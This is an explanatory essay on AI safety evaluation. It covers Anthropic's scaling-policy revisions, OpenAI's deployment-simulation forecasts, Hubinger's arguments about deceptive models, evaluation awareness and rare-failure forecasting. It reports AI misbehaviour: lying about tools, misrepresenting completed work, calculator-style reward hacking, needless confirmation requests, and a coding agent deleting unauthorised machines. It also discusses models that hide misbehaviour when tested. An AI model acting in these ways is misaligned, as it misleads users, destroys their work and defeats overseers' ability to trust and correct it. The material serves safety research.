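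The second addition is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of non-binding goals on which Anthropic grades itself. One goal, set in February for completion by 1 January 2027, was to find jailbreaks internally at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. Anthropic wrote beforehand that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, which is close to a forecast. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with the results of bounties run between April and September.

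Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3, thought the new version would also stop the old requirements from distorting the company's assessment of risk. Staff no longer have to argue that a model is below a threshold or that the safeguards meet the standard to avoid a pause. They can raise their estimate of the risk in a Risk Report without triggering a pause.

Anthropic has since made at least one such revision, raising its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in August. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved during cybersecurity evaluations. A record of passes and failures would not have shown this change.

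Critics replied that a company can describe a danger accurately and carry on regardless. One argued that public reports would not stop developers from doing what they most wanted, which was to train and release more powerful models. Another recalled Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company to the mast. This critic said the policy had never been a commitment if leaders could rewrite it once it became inconvenient.

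GovAI researchers Williams and Freund weigh both sides in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted far more attention than publishing a report that finds the risk too high and defends the release anyway. Anthropic also sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

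Even so, they came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old policy had an escape clause letting it relax its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to pass the same threshold. If Anthropic had kept the promise and then used the clause, it would have had an incentive to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer that the company say honestly what it will do.

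The critics are right that, under version 3, a bad test result no longer commits Anthropic to stopping. It is harder to show that the old commitment would have stopped a dangerous model, because it had an escape clause and it was unclear whether models had crossed the thresholds. But OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra when the model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, which suggests that such thresholds can be useful.

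Cybersecurity may suit thresholds better than biology does. Evaluators can see within days whether a model has broken into a hardened browser, while a biology trial with novices takes months and may still be inconclusive. A developer could therefore keep firm thresholds where tests are quick and conclusive, and rely more on broader risk assessments elsewhere. The European code also limits how far its signatories can move away from thresholds.

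### The judgements of November 2026

Anthropic has kept revising its thresholds. In 2026, it changed the definition for automated research in April and July, and the one for novel chemical and biological weapons in May. The July revision, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (Anthropic, 2026), was still the newest version listed when Anthropic (2026) last updated its policy page on 2 December.

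The threshold for novel weapons now concerns a model that could replace the rare experts even a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon capable of harm on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. Because so few people have this expertise, evaluators have few candidates to recruit as testers and graders.

On 9 November, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that it had not crossed this threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes some of the evidence. Participants used the model on demanding scientific tasks, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and another rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. But no submission had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model also made frequent errors of judgement,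 such as overestimating the originality of small variations on existing work.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who reviews system cards in detail, agreed with the decision but complained that nobody had said what higher number would have changed it. The time saved had nearly doubled while feasibility remained poor, and readers couldn't tell how Anthropic would weigh a result in which both rose. He expects some model to eventually overcome the weaknesses that held back its predecessors, and he is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance".

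A stated pass mark would answer the complaint about the missing number, but it wouldn't warn evaluators of a sudden jump. If they had predicted a feasibility score of 3 for the next model and it scored 7, they would know that their theory of its progress was wrong, even if the pass mark was 8, but only after they ran the test. To foresee the jump, they would need a theory of what is holding feasibility down and some way to see that obstacle weakening. A trend line through earlier models would probably miss the jump.

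Mowshowitz disagreed with Anthropic about automated AI research. Under version 3.4, a company crosses the automated research threshold if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI is plausibly responsible for doubling the rate of progress. In Anthropic's example, developers normally make a ninefold advance each year by using 3 times as much computing power and methods that are 3 times more efficient. Doubling the rate would mean two such advances in a year, or an 81-fold advance.

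The July revision excludes cases in which AI speeds up research but other factors slow it down, leaving overall progress no faster than before. Anthropic says the threshold has been difficult to put into measurable terms. Mowshowitz pointed to a recent METR estimate that AI was accelerating AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. The estimate is too close to the threshold to show whether it has been met, particularly since doubling researchers' productivity need not double the rate of progress.

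In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic judged that the model had not met the automated research threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day, in a filing for its stock-market listing, it told investors that the company had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, explains that both statements can be true because the system card concerns one model, while the filing relies on Anthropic's overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

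Under the old policy, crossing a threshold like this could have led to a pause. Version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay in only two situations. In one, it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all its relevant competitors can make such an argument and Anthropic's own safeguards are weaker than theirs. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but admits it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. Crossing the threshold still has some definite consequences, including outside review of heavily redacted Risk Reports on models that meet it.

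Many critics think this is far too little. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's listing raised more than $81 billion, the Center for AI Safety released a statement about the company's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people have signed it, according to the Center's own newsletter, *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic had acknowledged part of the problem in October, when it said that policies against releasing dangerous models may also need to address the pace of research. It plans to publish a framework on this by 15 January 2027, according to *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026).

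In its November determination, Anthropic declared a threshold met because of a prediction, whereas developers usually test a model first and then decide whether it has crossed a line. If Anthropic published the rate of progress it expects and by what date, outsiders could later check whether the prediction was right.

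## How well predictions have matched behaviour after release

OpenAI has forecast how often a new model will misbehave in ordinary ChatGPT conversations. Williams and colleagues compared such forecasts with what happened after release for the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which write out their reasoning before they answer. Most forecasts were fairly close, and a few were badly wrong. GPT-5.4 was the only model whose outcomes the researchers had not seen when they made their forecasts, and their forecasts for it were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change.

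### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Their method, deployment simulation, has five steps:

1. Researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
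4. The researchers add anything important to their list and fix the instructions that an AI grader will use to recognise each kind of misbehaviour. The grader then labels the replies, and the rate it finds is the forecast.
5. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

Suppose a user asked GPT-5.2 in January to look up an exchange rate. In the simulation, GPT-5.4 answers the same question after the same earlier messages, and the user never sees the answer. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how people would respond to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

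The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Around 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All the conversations came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers removed identifying information first. They left out business accounts, the Codex coding agent and any conversation with an attached file, so the results give little evidence about those uses.

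The grader, GPT-5 Thinking, looked for 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern harmful content, such as harassment, help with violent crime, or encouraging emotional dependence on the model. The other nine mostly concern dishonesty, such as lying about what a tool returned or promising to keep working in the background when the model can't. Because the same grader labels replies before and after release, a forecast can match the later rate even if the grader flags too many or too few replies both times.

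### Three hypotheses and a late change

Williams and colleagues preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4. The first was that their forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate would match GPT-5.2's.

The second was that they would be more accurate than estimates from Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI reports in its system cards. The test uses real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved, so its failure rates are far higher than in ordinary use. To turn a test score into a forecast, the researchers compared three earlier models' scores with their real rates, fitted a line on logarithmic scales, and used it to estimate GPT-5.4's rate from its score. They could do this for nine of the content categories.

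The third hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. The researchers chose that figure because they assumed that they would find, through their audit, any behaviour that occurred at least ten times in a sample of 700,000 replies. A behaviour at the 0.003% rate should occur about 20 times in a sample of that size, and would occur fewer than ten times in only one of 200 such samples.

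The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on 20 April they registered new forecasts, a day before they first looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but those forecasts came too late to inform the decision to release the model.

After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. A programming error had made the Challenging Prompts estimates worse than they should have been, and a copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 replies instead of 267.7.

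| Forecasts for GPT-5.4 | Against "no change" | Against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Registered 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20 categories (*p* = 0.64) | Better in 7 of 9 (*p* = 0.13) |
| Registered 20 April, outcomes unseen | Better in 12 of 20 (*p* = 0.20) | Better in 8 of 9 (*p* = 0.006) |
| April forecasts, mistakes corrected | Better in 11 of 20 (*p* = 0.66) | Better in 6 of 9 (*p* = 0.047) |

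The *p*-values come from comparing average log scores. If neither forecaster were better, each category's difference in score would be equally likely to favour either one. Nine categories give 512 ways to assign signs to the differences, and 24 of these favour the simulation at least as much as the corrected result did, so the *p*-value is 24/512, or 0.047.

That result is suggestive at best. The researchers write that it "should not be described as confirmatory" because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March forecasts, the only ones they made before release, did not significantly beat either rival.

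The audit of real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour, which is consistent with the third hypothesis. The strength of this evidence depends on how well the audit can detect new kinds of misbehaviour, and the only evidence of that is one earlier success, with a fairly common behaviour.

### What the simulation predicted well

The simulation predicted the direction of large changes much more accurately than Challenging Prompts did. Across the three releases, 13 of the rates for which the two methods could be compared rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly for 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts for 7 (54%). Across all 20 categories, the simulation predicted the direction correctly for about 84% of changes this large.

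Thirteen cases is a small sample, and nine of them come from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which the researchers analysed in retrospect. In the four GPT-5.4 cases, the simulation was right every time and Challenging Prompts twice. Three of the prompts' six misses were in extremism. All four models had passed every prompt in that category, so the test could not have shown the changes in real use, where the rate rose, fell and rose again. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods were close to chance, with the simulation right 8 times and the prompts 9 times.

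The forecasts for GPT-5.4 include some impressive successes and some large failures. These are rates per 100,000 replies:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
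| Misrepresenting completed work | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The best evidence for the method is that it predicted the tripling of lies about tools. The simulation's estimate was within 5% of the new rate, while a forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate would have missed the increase.

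Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across all three releases. Some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for repeating GPT-5.2's rates. Both methods are typically off by a factor of about 1.5.

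### Beating the prompts but not "no change"

The simulation beat Challenging Prompts, a test OpenAI uses in its system cards, but did not beat a forecast that assumed no change. Both results were possible partly because Challenging Prompts gave poor estimates of real rates. GPT-5.4 failed none of the prompts on non-violent wrongdoing, so the fitted line implied a rate of 0.7 per 100,000. The actual rate was 11.4, close to GPT-5.2's 13.3. On the nine categories where all three forecasts are available, assuming no change would also have beaten Challenging Prompts, by almost as much as the simulation did.

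The prompts are still useful as a stress test because they show how a model handles hard cases. But a developer can improve how a model handles those cases without much changing how often it misbehaves in ordinary use.

Another reason is that GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many categories, so a forecast of no change did well in them. The simulation also had a persistent bias in some categories. For instance, when the researchers simulated GPT-5.2 itself, they got 37.6 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was about 56. Their forecast of 36.5 for GPT-5.4 was also too low, apparently for the same reason.

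Such a bias does less damage to predictions of the direction of change. The researchers made those predictions by comparing a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so a bias that affects both largely cancels out. It does not cancel out when they compare a simulated rate with a real one.

The simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. Williams and colleagues reasonably care most about the large changes, but selecting those categories favours the simulation, because a prediction of "no change" was bound to be wrong in them. A developer about to release a model doesn't know which categories will change that much.

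The scoring rule also affected the result. The log score gives more weight to errors on common behaviours, so underestimating fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5 hurt the simulation's score more than underestimating calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The loss on fabricated facts almost exactly cancelled the gain on lying about tools.

### Tracing the worst error

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched for something. This is an odd form of reward hacking, which means earning credit in training without doing what the developers intended. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers found it in their audit when they later simulated that model's release, so OpenAI would have had a warning if the method had been in use at the time.

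The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate later found was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A forecast that reused GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been too low by a factor of about 3.

There were two obvious suspects. People might have asked GPT-5.4 for different things than they had asked GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment might have differed from the real one. To separate them, the researchers ran another simulation after the release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to conversations that users had actually had with GPT-5.4. The error then splits into two factors:

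forecast ÷ actual rate = (simulation on old conversations ÷ simulation on new conversations) × (simulation on new conversations ÷ actual rate)

The first factor reflects the changed mix of conversations, because both simulations use the same model and environment. The second reflects the difference in environment, because the simulation and real use have the same model and mix of conversations. The two effects can be in opposite directions, so a forecast may be accurate because two errors cancelled.

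The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8 in the error for calculator hacking.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they had generated the simulated replies through a different software system from the one that serves ChatGPT users, a problem they have since fixed. If they are right, rerunning the original forecast through the corrected system should give a rate of calculator hacking within a factor of about 2.5 of 35.2 per 100,000, so at least 14 per 100,000.

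The researchers also now think it may be better to replay the most recent conversations. They had drawn on a long period to get a broad range of uses, but later found that the rate of a given misbehaviour typically varied more from week to week under one model than between one model and the next. OpenAI had changed the models' standing instructions and other settings during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation. Because rates vary this way, a model has no single "rate after release" for a forecast to match. The figures for GPT-5.4 describe a two-week period that began a week after its launch.

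This is a good example of what Deming meant by "study". The researchers had predicted a number, so they could see that they were wrong, look for the cause, and find a fault in their own method. They revised their account of the simulation, but they still haven't explained why GPT-5.4 used the browser as a calculator three times as often as GPT-5.2.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a blog post published the day the study was announced, presents the results more favourably than the paper does. It omits the failed test against "no change" and reports only the comparison for categories that changed a lot. It calls the GPT-5.4 predictions preregistered without mentioning that the researchers revised them after release. It says the largest errors can be "roughly 10x larger" than the typical factor of 1.5, which implies a factor of about 15, but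 the paper's worst error for GPT-5.4 is a factor of 21. In one place it credits the method with finding calculator hacking before release, although the audit took place afterwards. The post does acknowledge that if a simulation is occasionally far off, a developer who sees a predicted jump in some misbehaviour can't tell whether the jump is real.

### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay private ChatGPT conversations, so Williams and colleagues tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection. In 2023 and 2024, people got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish their anonymised conversations. The team replayed 100,000 of these with each of the three newer models.

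Predictions from WildChat conversations were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for predictions from recent private conversations. The WildChat predictions also correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in a given category 63.9% of the time, where guessing would be right half the time. That is a modest result, but the WildChat conversations were two or three years old and came from people who knew that others might read them.

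*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 categories. 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. The real rates differed by a factor of up to 10,000, so an outsider could use such forecasts to tell common failures from rare ones, but not to judge whether a rate is just above or below a limit.

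GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often when replying to users in old WildChat conversations as it did in real use, even though the models that originally answered those users were released long before the behaviour appeared. An outside auditor could therefore have found the problem without OpenAI's data.

Predictions from WildChat were much less accurate for the six categories that Sheahan and Carroll regard as most relevant to agents, models that carry out long tasks using tools. These categories include lying about tools, misrepresenting completed work and calculator hacking. Errors were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations contain at most two user messages, and few resemble the work people now give to agents. The same post also gives an average error of 3.6 across eight misalignment categories, six of which are the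 agentic ones, so the two figures must use different measures. Sheahan and Carroll call the 37-fold figure "raw", so it may include ratios with very small rates that they smooth out elsewhere.

Outsiders also can't usually see a model's full reasoning, which the grader used to judge whether the model was being dishonest. When Sheahan and Carroll hid the reasoning, the average error for misalignment categories rose from 3.6 to 4.0. Williams and colleagues report a rise from 2.5 to 3.1, which was not statistically significant. The post attributes such differences to the extra models it covers. Errors grew most for forecasts of concealed uncertainty, where they roughly tripled, as one would expect when the grader can't see what the model was unsure about.

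Sheahan and Carroll then used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged the replies, and its ranking agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models with published results from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing models in invented high-stakes situations. This is agreement between two tests, and nobody has checked either ranking against the other companies' private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both tests may largely measure ordinary quality, such as how often a model makes things up.

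### Simulating the tools of coding agents

Agents are harder to simulate because their behaviour depends on their environment. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one session, reading files, running programs and contacting other computers. Researchers can rarely recreate all of that exactly. They also can't safely give an unreleased model access to the real systems, because it might cause the harm they are trying to predict, such as deleting data or leaking secrets.

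Williams and colleagues had another language model play the part of the tools. When the agent asks to run a command, this simulator writes the response that the real system might have given. They tried it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, and gave the simulator four kinds of help:

- **The original session.** If the new agent runs the same command as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure of the network.
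- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run many commands on a copy and report what happens.
- **A database of past tool calls and responses,** which shows what a particular tool's output normally looks like.
- **Read-only access to network services,** so that the simulator can look up information without changing anything.

To test how realistic the simulation was, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 a real ending and a simulated ending to the same session and asked which was real. GPT-5.4 picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the simulation had no extra help, and 49.5% of the time when it had all four kinds, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing.

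A simulation that fools a judge could still give the wrong rate of misbehaviour, especially if the judge doesn't notice the details that affect the agent. The researchers therefore also simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past sessions. The rates of misaligned behaviour were similar to those in the real sessions, and OpenAI describes them as "just about, within error bars". This shows that the simulator can reproduce a known result. It is weaker evidence about a new model, because the original session helps the simulator less when the new agent approaches the task differently.

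### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts but has had trouble checking them. Its *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) gave expected rates for the new model and warned that the estimates sometimes had "significant biases". In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), OpenAI wrote that it had since changed its simulation too much to compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts fairly with the real rates. It said it would make such comparisons a priority for future cards.

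In the first card, OpenAI predicted about 56 cases of harassment per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.5. In the second, it predicted 8.6 per 100,000 from GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. But when OpenAI simulated both models with the new method, it found no significant difference in harassment, so most of the apparent improvement must come from the change in method.

A company can improve its method and still check the forecasts made with the old one. OpenAI could keep a copy of the old grader and simulation, run them once more after release to score the old forecasts, and use the new version for the next model. Otherwise, a company that keeps improving its method may never find out how good any version was.

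OpenAI began to report a useful check that it can run before release. It simulates the current model on that model's own conversations and compares the result with the real rates, which shows how much error the environment causes. For GPT-5.5, the typical error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, and some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were too large to be due to chance. OpenAI saw no calculator hacking in the simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had also found very little in the earlier simulation of GPT-5.4.

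One forecast about coding agents has a reported outcome. OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol on employees' Codex sessions and predicted that it would more often take actions that a reasonable user would not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. When the company monitored real use by its employees, it "saw increases of similar magnitude". In one case, a user authorised the agent to delete three virtual machines. When it couldn't find them, it chose three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work might have been lost.

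The agreement supports the method, particularly because the forecast was of a change for the worse. But the system card reports it in only one sentence, without the real rates needed to judge how similar the increases were. Some of the replayed sessions came from employees' use of an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the forecast was partly about a model already in use. The simulator was also less convincing this time, with the judge picking the simulated session 42% of the time.

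OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) contains a more definite forecast. In a simulation of more than 54,000 Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for behaviour at that level of severity or above. OpenAI can test this forecast against its employees' real use of Astra if it accounts for differences in the work they give the two models. The card's section on harmful content gives results from Challenging Prompts but no forecast of how often Astra would produce such content in ordinary use.

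## Whether predictive success extends to rare or concealed failures

Most of the misbehaviour that OpenAI has forecast occurs at least a few times in every 100,000 replies. The failures that most worry safety researchers may be much rarer, or may occur only when the context suggests that a model is not being tested. Advocates of understanding argue that accurate forecasts of common, visible behaviour help little with either kind of failure.

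### Hubinger's case for understanding

In *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations* (2023), Evan Hubinger was fairly content with tests of what models can do, but not with tests of how they tend to behave. A model with goals its developer would not want has a reason to behave well in every test, so that the developer won't retrain it. Hubinger thought catching such a model might be harder than training one that never becomes deceptive. He feared that regulators would adopt behavioural tests as the standard for safety, leaving developers little reason to work on preventing deception.

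Hubinger wanted developers to show that they understand what kind of model they got and why. The more capable the model, the more understanding they would have to show. They could study the model's internal workings or use any other method, such as an argument from how they trained it. He would keep behavioural tests too, partly because they might catch the first deceptive model, which researchers could then study closely.

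Hubinger had two objections to treating successful prediction of a model's behaviour as evidence of understanding. First, skill at predicting testable cases may not transfer to the case that matters, such as whether a model would turn on its developer once it could get away with it. Someone could get better at predicting language models in general by studying web text and practising guessing the next word, but would learn nothing about treachery. Second, a developer could make excellent forecasts by training a similar model and observing what it does, without knowing why either model behaves that way.

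Deployment simulation illustrates the second objection, because OpenAI could predict the jump in lies about tools by running the new model, without knowing the cause.

In *When can we trust model evaluations?*, also from 2023, Hubinger explains why evaluators can't simply stage the situation in which a model would misbehave. He uses Paul Christiano's example of RSA-2048, a very large published number whose factors evaluators don't know. A model could behave well until someone shows it the factors. It could check them by multiplying them together, but evaluators couldn't produce them for a test. Any other signal that is easy to verify and hard to fake would also work.

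Hubinger also sets out what evaluators must assume in order to trust each kind of evaluation:

| Evaluation | What evaluators must assume |
|---|---|
| Give the model a task | It isn't choosing its answers to mislead them |
| First train it on the task by rewarding success | It isn't avoiding successful attempts, which would leave nothing to reward |
| First train it on correct examples of the task | It can't interfere with the way training changes it |
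| Assess how well the developer understands it | Not yet known |

He thought the assumption about correct examples would hold until models were well beyond human ability. But training a model to do a task tests only its capability, so to assess propensity, evaluators still depend on the kind of test that is easiest to game.

In comments on the first article, Hubinger added that a test of understanding should demand worst-case guarantees. A developer who can explain average behaviour over a narrow range of cases may still miss a rare catastrophe, just as a behavioural test would. He also suggested a more practical standard: developers must explain exactly why every past failure occurred. This would work only if people could recover from the early failures. He hoped that a developer who could explain them all would understand enough to prevent failures nobody could recover from.

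OpenAI would not yet meet that standard for calculator hacking, because it hasn't explained why the behaviour became more common in GPT-5.4. The standard also doesn't cover failures that remain concealed, because developers can explain only the failures they have found.

Hubinger also suggested asking whether the developer can remove a failure purely by taking data out of the training set, which would help expose explanations that are merely excuses. Adding examples of good behaviour may suppress a failure whatever caused it, but a developer who only removes data has to know which data was responsible. Retraining a frontier model for each failure would be far too expensive, as he accepted, so the test would need a cheaper approximation.

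### Why a test result needs a theory

Two imaginary models show that the problem is wider than deception. The first is a table containing only the answers to the evaluators' questions about biological weapons, so it answers them all correctly and looks dangerous. The second recognises the same questions and passes them to a component that imitates an ignorant model, so it looks safe even though it answers everyone else expertly.

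Neither example is realistic, but the argument doesn't require them to be. Evaluators dismiss the table because they believe models learn general skills, and the second model because they believe current models don't distinguish tests from real use so reliably. Both beliefs are theories about how models work, and without some such theory the results apply only to the questions in the test. Two people with different theories can accept every result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous, and more results of the same kind won't settle the disagreement.

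Milder versions of both models exist. Astra, for instance, may have seen some of the answers to a cybersecurity test in training. Models also behave somewhat differently when they recognise a test.

Testing predictions easily exposes the table, because it fails on new questions. It exposes the second model only if evaluators can write questions that the model doesn't recognise as a test. Researchers who look inside a model still need a theory. If they treat a pattern of internal activity as a sign of deception, they are assuming that it means the same thing in new cases as in those used to identify it.

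### How easily models recognise tests

"Evaluation awareness" is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues measured how recognisable different kinds of test are. They collected exchanges with GPT-5.2 from traditional tests, real ChatGPT conversations and simulated conversations, then asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each exchange came from an evaluation or from real use.

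The copy classified between 98.9% and 100% of the exchanges from each group of traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. It relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it misclassified mostly involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

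This is strong evidence that traditional tests look unlike ordinary use, but weaker evidence about GPT-5.2's behaviour, because the copy was answering a direct question. GPT-5.2 may not have considered whether it was being tested while it was working, or may have behaved the same either way. In the reward-hacking tests, the copy recognised every exchange as a test, but GPT-5.2 had written in its reasoning that it was taking an alignment test in only 1.2% of them, compared with 26.8% of the scheming tests. In 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward-hacking tests, it reasoned about how its overseers would judge it, compared with 0.12% of real conversations.

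The similar rates for real and simulated conversations matter most if a model hides bad behaviour whenever it notices the usual signs of a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the conversations it takes to be real and never in those it takes to be tests, and that it tells the two apart about as well as GPT-5.2's copy did. It would misbehave in at most about 0.01% of conversations in a traditional test, but in about 0.95% in both the simulation and real use.

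The simulation could miss a failure triggered by a rarer signal, because past conversations may not contain that signal. The copy was also looking for evaluations in general, so its result doesn't rule out a model learning to recognise this particular kind of simulation.

Developers can't rely on a model to mention that it has recognised a test. In the system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic looked for signs of awareness in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, an online summary of the findings, gives a rate of about 29% of transcripts in the main set of behavioural tests. The model's individual turns divide as follows:

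| Sign of evaluation awareness | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| None | 83.0% |
| Unclear internal signs | 9.4% |
| Clear internal signs only | 6.5% |
| Written statement only | 0.8% |
| Both | 0.3% |

The model wrote that it might be taking a test in only about 4% of the turns with clear internal signs of that suspicion, so someone who read only the text would have missed nearly all of them. But the internal method found no clear sign in nearly three-quarters of the turns where the model stated its suspicion, which made up 1.1% of turns.

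Anthropic has also tested whether awareness affects behaviour by suppressing the internal activity associated with it. In Claude Opus 4.6, this caused "modest increases" in some kinds of misbehaviour, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed the effect. Mowshowitz agreed with Anthropic that awareness wasn't yet distorting the results much, but predicted that later models would recognise tests more often and mention it less.

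By June 2026, Anthropic was reporting that evaluation awareness in Mythos 5 was significant and "not always verbalized". *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique, argues that Anthropic's methods underestimate evaluation awareness. It also points out that the AI evaluators come largely from the same family as the model they test, so they may share its blind spots.

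### Failures too rare to appear in a sample

A rare failure can escape a test even when the model hides nothing. By the rule of three, a clean record in 100,000 samples leaves room for a failure rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. The chance of missing a failure altogether rises quickly as it gets rarer:

| True failure rate | Chance of seeing none in 100,000 samples | Expected failures in a billion uses |
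|---|---|---|
| 3 in 100,000 | 5% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 37% | 10,000 |
| 1 in a million | 90% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 99% | 100 |

Even a simulation of a million conversations would have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to go wrong, then correcting for the bias this introduces.

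In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues tried to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. Because a model's replies vary, a request it refuses once may succeed on the thousandth attempt. They therefore estimated the probability that each request would produce the unwanted behaviour. Even if all 1,000 requests in a test pass, each has its own estimated probability of failure.

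Most of the danger comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will usually include worse ones. To forecast how much worse, Jones and colleagues proceeded in four steps:

1. They converted each request's probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
2. They took the ten highest scores and noted what fraction of requests scored at least that high.
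3. They fitted a straight line relating the score to the logarithm of that fraction. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives a reason to expect the far end of many distributions to follow such a line.
4. They extended the line to find the score that only 1 request in *n* would reach, and converted it back into a probability.

If *Q*(*n*) is that probability, the straight line means that

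−ln *Q*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(−*k*)

where *C* and *k* are constants that come from the fitted line. Suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, the top 1 in 100 have at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the top 1 in 1,000 have at least a 1-in-10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in *n* then multiplies −ln *Q* by two-thirds. The top 1 in 10,000 should have a chance of at least 1 in 460, and the top 1 in 100,000 a chance of at least 1 in 60. The developer may not have seen a single harmful answer, but can expect to see some if 100,000 such requests arrive and people repeat the worst of them.

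### How good the rare-event forecasts were

The main experiments used requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When the researchers used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of settings, 72% of their forecasts for the worst request were that close.

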